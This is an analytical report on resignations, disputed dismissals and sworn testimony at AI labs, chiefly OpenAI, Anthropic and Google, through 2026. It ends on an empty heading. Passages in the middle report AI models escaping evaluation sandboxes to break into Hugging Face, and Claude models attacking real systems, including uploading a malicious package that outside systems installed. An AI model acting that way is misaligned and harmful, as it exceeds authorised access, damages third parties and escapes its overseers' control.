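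Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address Leike's specific point about computing power. Leike joined Anthropic within the month, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, though he could just as well have chosen Anthropic because he believed what he had written.

William Saunders, a researcher on the same team, had left that February because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, left that spring for much the same reason. Saunders later compared OpenAI to the builders of the *Titanic*, a comparison nobody can test. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced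 models, including GPT-4. This could be checked against OpenAI's security records, but outsiders cannot see them. Lying to Congress is a crime, so the claim deserves more weight than it would in a post on X.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, he referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and warned of dangers well beyond AI. Many commentators inferred that Anthropic had compromised on safety. Gizmodo also thought Sharma was hinting that the company might not be living up to its image.

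Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and at Anthropic, but he named no decision, model or manager. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. The letter is sincere testimony that someone in a senior research job felt pressure to set his values aside, but it is too vague to be evidence for or against any particular thing Anthropic did.

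### Advertising and military work

Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski each objected to a single business decision at OpenAI, so the basic facts of both cases are easier to establish.

Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the *New York Times*. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had nothing to sell them. OpenAI had promised that advertisers would neither influence answers nor see conversations. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but thought the income would give the company strong reasons to weaken them later. She saw Facebook as a precedent.

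Users could confirm that the advertisements existed, but it is harder for them to check whether OpenAI keeps its rules, because a user who gets a biased answer has no unbiased version to compare it with.

Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement to do classified work for the Defense Department, which Altman had announced after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. She objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before settling its limits. Although she did not oppose all military use of AI, she said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more thought. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

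The reply does not quite address Kalinowski's objection, since a rushed contract can still have good terms. A few days before she left, Altman had admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement. Of the charges made by people leaving OpenAI, hers is perhaps the one the company has most clearly confirmed. It is also among the narrowest, and does not concern how OpenAI prepares for a loss of control.

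### The race and the July 2026 staff letter

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier, after about four years of working on safety there. He said the pace of AI development terrified him. He argued that a race to AGI was a very risky gamble because no lab knew how to align such a system, and even a lab that wanted to be careful would face competitors willing to cut corners. He did not accuse OpenAI of any particular failing. His concerns applied to every leading lab, and in 2026 many employees of those labs signed a similar statement.

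In late July 2026, staff at several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatures in July. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports more than 1,300 by 9 September.

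The signatories had in mind an example from July, when OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff did not notice at the time.

The letter is an unusual protest because company leaders also signed it. Lichtenberg lists Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and Amodei also signed. An engineer risks little by signing a letter alongside the chief executive, so the signatures are weak evidence of dissent inside the companies. They are better evidence that worry about the race is common among people well placed to know, and not only among those who resign. The signatories addressed the government rather than their employers and asked for help with a coordinated slowdown, so no company had to give anything up unless the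 government acted.

### Jacob Coxon's charges against OpenAI and Anthropic

Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. Revkin (2026) reprinted the thread the same evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Nolan dates the thread to a Monday, but Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, dates it to Tuesday, 8 September, which is consistent with Revkin's newsletter.

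Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it more cautious. At both companies he researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, but his work was on making models more capable. He was therefore well placed to judge how hard the companies were pushing to advance their models, but less able to judge the quality of their safety research.

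He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that helps to build its own more capable successors. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

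Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, as Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He does not seem to consider the charge against Anthropic the worse one, though at first glance it is, since people who understand a danger have less excuse for adding to it. Grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, suggest a smaller gap between the companies. In summer 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C for their safety practices, and both a D+ for existential safety. The grades do not take account of the Hugging Face attack because the institute considered only evidence from before 3 June.

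His description of OpenAI is harder to check. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. So at least one of OpenAI's leaders had considered the stakes, and described them in almost the same words as Coxon. That doesn't refute Coxon, who wrote about "many" people there. His claim is still an impression of what colleagues take seriously, though more than two years at the company give him a reasonable basis for it.

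The charge against Anthropic is consistent with the company's own statements. In February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to halt development, it argued that a lab that paused alone would leave the field to less cautious rivals, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon attributes much the same reasoning to his former colleagues.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate for the pressure it faced. In an interview for *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia"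 about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing on.

Coxon's main accusation, that neither company is acting responsibly, is therefore a judgement about whether any private company should attempt this at all, and no audit of Anthropic could settle it. The admission does make him more believable on other points, since someone out to damage Anthropic would hardly have volunteered it.

Coxon had little reason to talk about extinction to make Anthropic's products sound powerful, as sceptics have long suspected labs of doing. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, with the company about to go public. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. He may gain in other ways. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* the story before he posted it, and he has said he might go into independent commentary, or work for an auditor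 or another outside body that holds labs to account.

Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had alarmed the public without answering the most essential question, what people are supposed to do about it. That is fair for the general reader, but Coxon did have proposals for the industry. In the thread he favoured agreements between US labs to pace their work, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing limits on AI that improves itself. He also asked researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

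### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day, several of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

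Hubinger's statement went further than Brundage's in 2024. Brundage said that no lab was ready but was careful not to say that the labs were off track. Hubinger, whose job requires him to know, came close to saying that his own employer was off track.

Hubinger only partly agrees with Coxon. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or within about four years, while Hubinger spoke of the next ten years and called the risk from current models low. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger, who expects at least the same risk within ten years, is considerably more pessimistic than those researchers were.

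Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, gave the fullest statement, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible competitors would otherwise win. He wrote that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have "nothing that can robustly align them". The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI good enough at alignment to train its successors better than people can train today's models.

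Marks wrote that AIs from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies" without being asked to. This describes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident well but fits Anthropic's incidents less well, judging by the assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September and that Gonzales summarises. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the open internet. The models had been told to attack something, and they attacked real targets. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

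Anthropic first said that the models seemed to think they were still inside a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, after finding that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when researchers told it unambiguously that its actions were affecting the real internet. Marks was right that models from more than one lab had broken into real companies, but somewhat imprecise about how this happened.

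Hubinger, Marks and Coxon agree on nearly all the facts, but Coxon resigned and the other two stayed. Marks says he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. A safety researcher has a better reason to stay than Coxon had, because anyone who shares their view of the danger must think that pretraining research brings it closer. The posts by Hubinger and Marks also weaken one common reason for resigning. Hinton felt he had to leave Google to speak freely, but they gave a bleaker public assessment than his while still employed by Anthropic.

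### Anthropic's response

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented at first. An Anthropic spokesperson then said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, though it had removed the policy's pledge to halt seven months earlier. The company also told WIRED about its research into how models work internally, and argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate.

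None of this contradicted Coxon, and Amodei soon said of him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in an essay on 12 September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). He also warned that large numbers of AI agents could slip out of human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

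paddo's complaint is that Amodei agreed with the whistleblower and then published a plan to keep building. Altman had answered Leike in much the same way two years earlier. Agreeing with a critic costs a chief executive very little, and it leaves open whether anything will change. What the companies do with their models is better evidence, and in the weeks around Coxon's resignation it was mixed. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. On 28 August it began to train a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the most capable it had released, as it told reporters on the day Coxon resigned.

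### Public attention and the political reaction

Coxon's thread had more than 100 million views within days and 169 million by 13 September. Leike's thread drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first two days. Huamani writes that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

Coxon attributed the difference to timing, after a summer in which models had escaped from their tests. Lichtenberg gives more weight to public anger about data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how a claim can come to seem plausible just because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims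 as easily as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Leike or Hinton.

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, said the people building AI admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, and promoted his bill to pause development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. According to Lichtenberg, no earlier resignation had produced such a bipartisan response. Sanders, however, had been working on his bill before Coxon posted.

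The Trump administration did not change its position, and on the day Coxon resigned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Coxon had heard the same argument inside Anthropic about its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who supports regulation, doubted that the labs themselves wanted to be restrained, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

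## Dismissals whose cause is disputed

Since 2020, five disputes over why someone was dismissed have become public at Google and OpenAI. Coxon and the others who resigned could choose when to leave and what reason to give, but a company that dismisses someone gives its own reason, and outsiders rarely see the records needed to check it.

| Person | Company and date | Company's account | Employee's account | What would help settle it |
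|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 | She resigned | Google fired her | Her email setting conditions for staying |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, February 2021 | She took confidential files | Most of the allegations were news to her | A log of the files she moved |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, spring 2024 | He leaked information | A security memo to the board was a major reason | His formal warning and notes of the dismissal |
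| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, January 2026 | She discriminated against a male colleague | The allegation is false | The complaint and OpenAI's findings |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | They mishandled sensitive information | They put safety before the company's interests | The rules on sharing and their messages to outsiders |

### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

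Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, a coauthor and linguist at the University of Washington, gave the draft to MIT Technology Review for *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

The draft described four risks. Training large models uses a lot of energy, and the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations while climate change harms poorer communities most. The models learn from collections of text too large for anyone to check, so they reproduce racist and sexist language and underrepresent people who write little online. Companies put research effort into systems that manipulate language without understanding it, because these make money. The text the models produce is convincing enough to mislead people.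 Google's search engine already relied on a language model, so the paper concerned the company's main business.

Both sides agree that Google's managers told the authors to withdraw the paper after they had submitted it to a conference, but disagree about the review. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Gebru wrote to an internal group for women and their allies that she had told the press and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both emails in full. The two accounts are compatible, because Gebru described early notice of the project and Dean described the delivery of a finished draft.

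On content, Dean objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references, and according to MIT Technology Review it mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that they were not enough. Dean may still have been right that particular papers were missing. However, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru wrote that she could learn the criticisms only by having her manager read them to her from a confidential document, and that she could not find out who had written it.

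Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she demanded the exact feedback and the names of everyone consulted, and said that otherwise she would leave and agree an end date. "We accept and respect her decision to resign," he wrote. Gebru replied on Twitter that she hadn't resigned but "had asked for simple conditions first", and had said she would respond after her holiday, Information Age reported. Google cut off her account before she returned.

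According to Fortune (2020), Gebru also said that her managers cited her email to the women's group as the reason for ending her employment immediately, calling it inconsistent with a manager's duties. If she reported this accurately, Google's account is incomplete, since a company doesn't need to cite misconduct to accept a resignation. Most likely, Gebru threatened to resign at a later date and Google dismissed her before she could.

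Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that nobody had published the email with her conditions. Its wording would show how firm the threat was, but outsiders would need the confidential review to learn why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within two days. The total had passed 4,500 by 8 December, according to a BBC report quoted in Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020). ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* reports that the letter accused Google of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing". The number of signatures is good evidence of how much trust Google had lost among researchers, but few signatories can have known what the managers discussed.

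### Margaret Mitchell and the missing file log

Mitchell, another coauthor of the paper, objected both inside the company and in public to how Google treated Gebru. Shortly before Google began investigating Mitchell, she emailed the company that firing Gebru was "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat. She had also warned that Google's new review of papers on "sensitive topics" could lead to censorship, according to a Reuters article quoted in Mind Matters' *Another AI Ethics Head at Google Gets Fired Over Diversity Issues* (2021).

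Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. A Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick (2021) puts the lockout at five weeks, but it was probably closer to one month, because Gebru wrote on 20 January that it would last "at least a few days" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

Google said its review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Without flatly denying the allegations, Mitchell said she didn't know about them and that "most of that is news to me", according to the CNN report in KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*.

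Both sides accept that Google investigated and fired her, but the claim of misconduct is supported only by Google's account. A log of the files and the addresses they went to would show whether she broke the rules. To tell whether Google would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same thing, one would have to know how it had treated similar breaches by other people.

A few hours before Mitchell announced her dismissal, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure. Google had finished an inquiry into the departure and did not publish the findings, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), but it announced several changes, including tying executives' pay to diversity and inclusion. Gebru had complained in her last email that managers had no incentive to hire women, so the pay change moved Google towards what she wanted. It did not address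 her other complaint, that managers could order researchers to withdraw a paper without discussion. The day before the apology, Google had also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021).

### Whether the Google cases concern safety

If safety includes preventing present harm, Gebru's departure is at least partly a safety case. The paper concerned bias, misinformation and environmental damage, and the conflict began when Google wanted it withdrawn. But Gebru first said that Dean had fired her for the email to the women's group, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That email was about both the paper and Google's treatment of women and Black employees. The paper may have started the conflict without being the reason Google ended her employment.

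Mitchell's case is weaker even in this sense. She worked on present harms and criticised the review of sensitive papers, but Google said it dismissed her over her handling of data. Her dismissal counts as safety-driven only if that was not the real reason, or not the only one.

Neither case concerns loss of control. The draft paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about companies building systems too large to check, and argued that these systems did not really understand language. Gebru's later work, including her writing on exploited data workers, also dealt with present harms. The two departures therefore reveal almost nothing directly about how seriously Google took the risks of superintelligence.

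The cases of Gebru and Mitchell are indirectly connected to later safety disputes, because a company that can make its researchers withdraw a paper on bias without telling them who objected can do the same with a paper on loss of control. Their cases belong in the history of safety disputes even though most of the later ones were about larger catastrophes, but they were not early warnings about superintelligence.

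### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The Information broke the news of his dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person, but could not say what he had allegedly leaked. OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, on the same allegation.

Aschenbrenner gave his version of events in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign states from stealing its algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He shared it with a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had done so, and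 HR gave him a formal warning.

Months later a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman. OpenAI searched his files and found that he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security. He said this was normal practice at the time, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced a four-year timetable for the Superalignment team, which implied similar dates.

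He said OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He said the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

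Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns and that OpenAI fired him. They dispute the role of the memo, but their accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If OpenAI treated the memo as a first offence and the document as a second, its spokesperson could sincerely blame the leak and Aschenbrenner could sincerely blame the memo. The written warning and a record of the final meeting would show whether OpenAI treated them this way. The document would show how serious the leak was, and at least three people outside OpenAI have read it.

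The *Times* reported that the memo came after a hack in early 2023, in which someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. That hack is unlikely to be the incident that made Aschenbrenner go to the board. According to CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the hack and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined, whereas the incident he described happened after he had joined and written the memo. The hack and Saunders' later Senate testimony support the memo's general claim that OpenAI had security weaknesses, but they do not help explain why Aschenbrenner lost his job.

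Aschenbrenner gave up nearly $1 million in shares rather than sign OpenAI's exit terms, so he was willing to lose money to be free to speak. He also stood to gain from speaking. Two months after his dismissal, he published a manifesto on AGI that made him famous, and he later started a hedge fund based on its ideas (Fortune, 2025).

### Ryan Beiermeister and adult content

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February. The company told her that the termination was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

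She had also opposed the "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026) says she was concerned about users' well-being and children's safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Many headlines paired Beiermeister's dismissal with her objection to adult mode, as Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* does, which could lead readers to infer that the objection caused the dismissal. But in her quoted denial, Beiermeister rejects the discrimination allegation and does not say she lost her job for opposing adult mode. Of the OpenAI cases, hers gives the least reason to suspect a dispute about safety, though the suspicion isn't absurd.

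The date of the colleague's complaint would help show whether the dismissal was retaliation. If the complaint came before the dismissed employee criticised adult mode, retaliation would be harder to believe. A later complaint would not prove retaliation, because she could have been right about adult mode and still have treated a colleague unfairly. OpenAI's findings would be better evidence, but publishing them would expose the colleague too.

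### The three researchers who worked with outsiders

The most recent dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni shortly before 9 October 2026, when it said publicly that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

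Korbak said OpenAI told him that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had shared.

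Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that they had kept to "the working norms of the time" and that colleagues could no longer tell what was allowed. Aschenbrenner had made the same defence. An employee can follow the usual practice and still break a written rule, especially where safety staff routinely consult outsiders. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the rule and a redacted description of what each person shared. METR presumably has its own copies of Korbak's messages.

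All three had safety jobs, and two had helped to investigate one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures. The dismissals are bad for safety even if OpenAI's reason is true, because other researchers may now tell outside investigators less. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

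A lawsuit is more likely than a public argument to bring out documents about a disputed dismissal. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. His claim is so far only an allegation, but if the case goes ahead, the court can order xAI to hand over its records and require its managers to answer questions under oath.

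## Sworn testimony on the OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying publicly little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He returned within five days. Much of what the public now knows about the reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In 2025, lawyers deposed the people involved, questioning them under oath before the trial. The court unsealed parts of the depositions in January 2026, as Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The trial began that April.

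Witnesses in a lawsuit can be prosecuted for lying, as Saunders could have been for his Senate testimony. Opposing lawyers can also produce their old messages and ask how they know what they claim. People who announced their resignations on X did not have to answer such questions. However, Musk owns a competing lab, and his lawyers had good reason to look for occasions when Altman had misled someone but no reason to ask about safety work that had gone well.

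### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, even at the expense of the business, and could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of her testimony, the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

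In autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and three outside directors, McCauley, the AI policy expert Helen Toner and Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

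Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the release. Directors who find out about a product from social media cannot have judged whether it was safe to release, although ChatGPT was not obviously dangerous.

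### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the three outside directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo about Altman and another about Brockman. On the first page of the Altman memo, he alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and wrote that Altman undermined executives and set them against one another. He testified that he thought dismissal was appropriate. He sent the memos by disappearing email because he worried they might leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman because he expected Altman to "find a way to make them disappear".

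The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how he knew, he said Murati had told him about a conversation with another executive. He had not checked with that executive, or with several other colleagues whose experiences he described, because it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

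Some of the secondhand claims may still be right. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos, also spoke to Y Combinator partners and founders and concluded that Altman's departure from Y Combinator was not entirely his own choice. Altman denies that he was fired.

Many of the complaints in the memo were about management. One was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected terms set by Dario Amodei, who, according to Sutskever, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever considered the terms unfair, though he admitted that he did not know them precisely. He still connected the complaints to safety, writing that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

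### Three alleged lapses in safety review

OpenAI was supposed to get approval from an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, before releasing some models and features. The directors had three main reasons to doubt what Altman told them about these reviews.

In December 2022, according to Farrow and Marantz, Altman assured the board that the panel had approved a variety of features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork, and it emerged that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users retrain the model for particular tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. Even if the panel's records confirmed that Altman's assurance was wrong, they would not establish whether he knew that at the time.

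As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefings. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* identifies the model as GPT-4 and the release as one of the warning signs that led to the firing. The accounts agree that Microsoft released a model too early, but it reflects on Altman that the board learned of this only by chance.

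The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, has the best evidence. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department thought the model did not need to go to the safety panel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Farrow and Marantz quote Kwon's written reply to her at the time, in which he wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". A company representative told them the matter was "not a big deal".

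Murati took part in both conversations and Kwon's message supports her, so Altman very probably misreported the lawyers' view. He may have misunderstood them, and Murati herself called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men. The episode also does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model went to the panel or whether Altman had opposed sending it.

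### Why the directors acted

Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act. The pattern included matters that had little to do with safety. In covering the trial, Field and Lopatto (2026) mainly emphasised Altman's failure to be open about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund.

Another complaint concerned Toner. In October 2023 she published a paper that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and favourable to Anthropic. Altman told him that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley denied ever saying so. Sutskever had some sympathy with Altman's view, calling the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he supported removing Toner, but a few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

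Murati, whose screenshots did much to bring about Altman's firing, testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints that she apparently gave to Altman. She described constant panic, changing priorities, and a $100 million revenue target that he believed OpenAI had to reach no matter how.

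The directors thought they could no longer believe the chief executive, partly because of what he had told them about safety reviews. They do not seem to have thought that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. They had also heard from Leike, who emailed board members after GPT-4's release that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first and safety third. He said much the same in public when he resigned a year later.

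### The firing and the staff revolt

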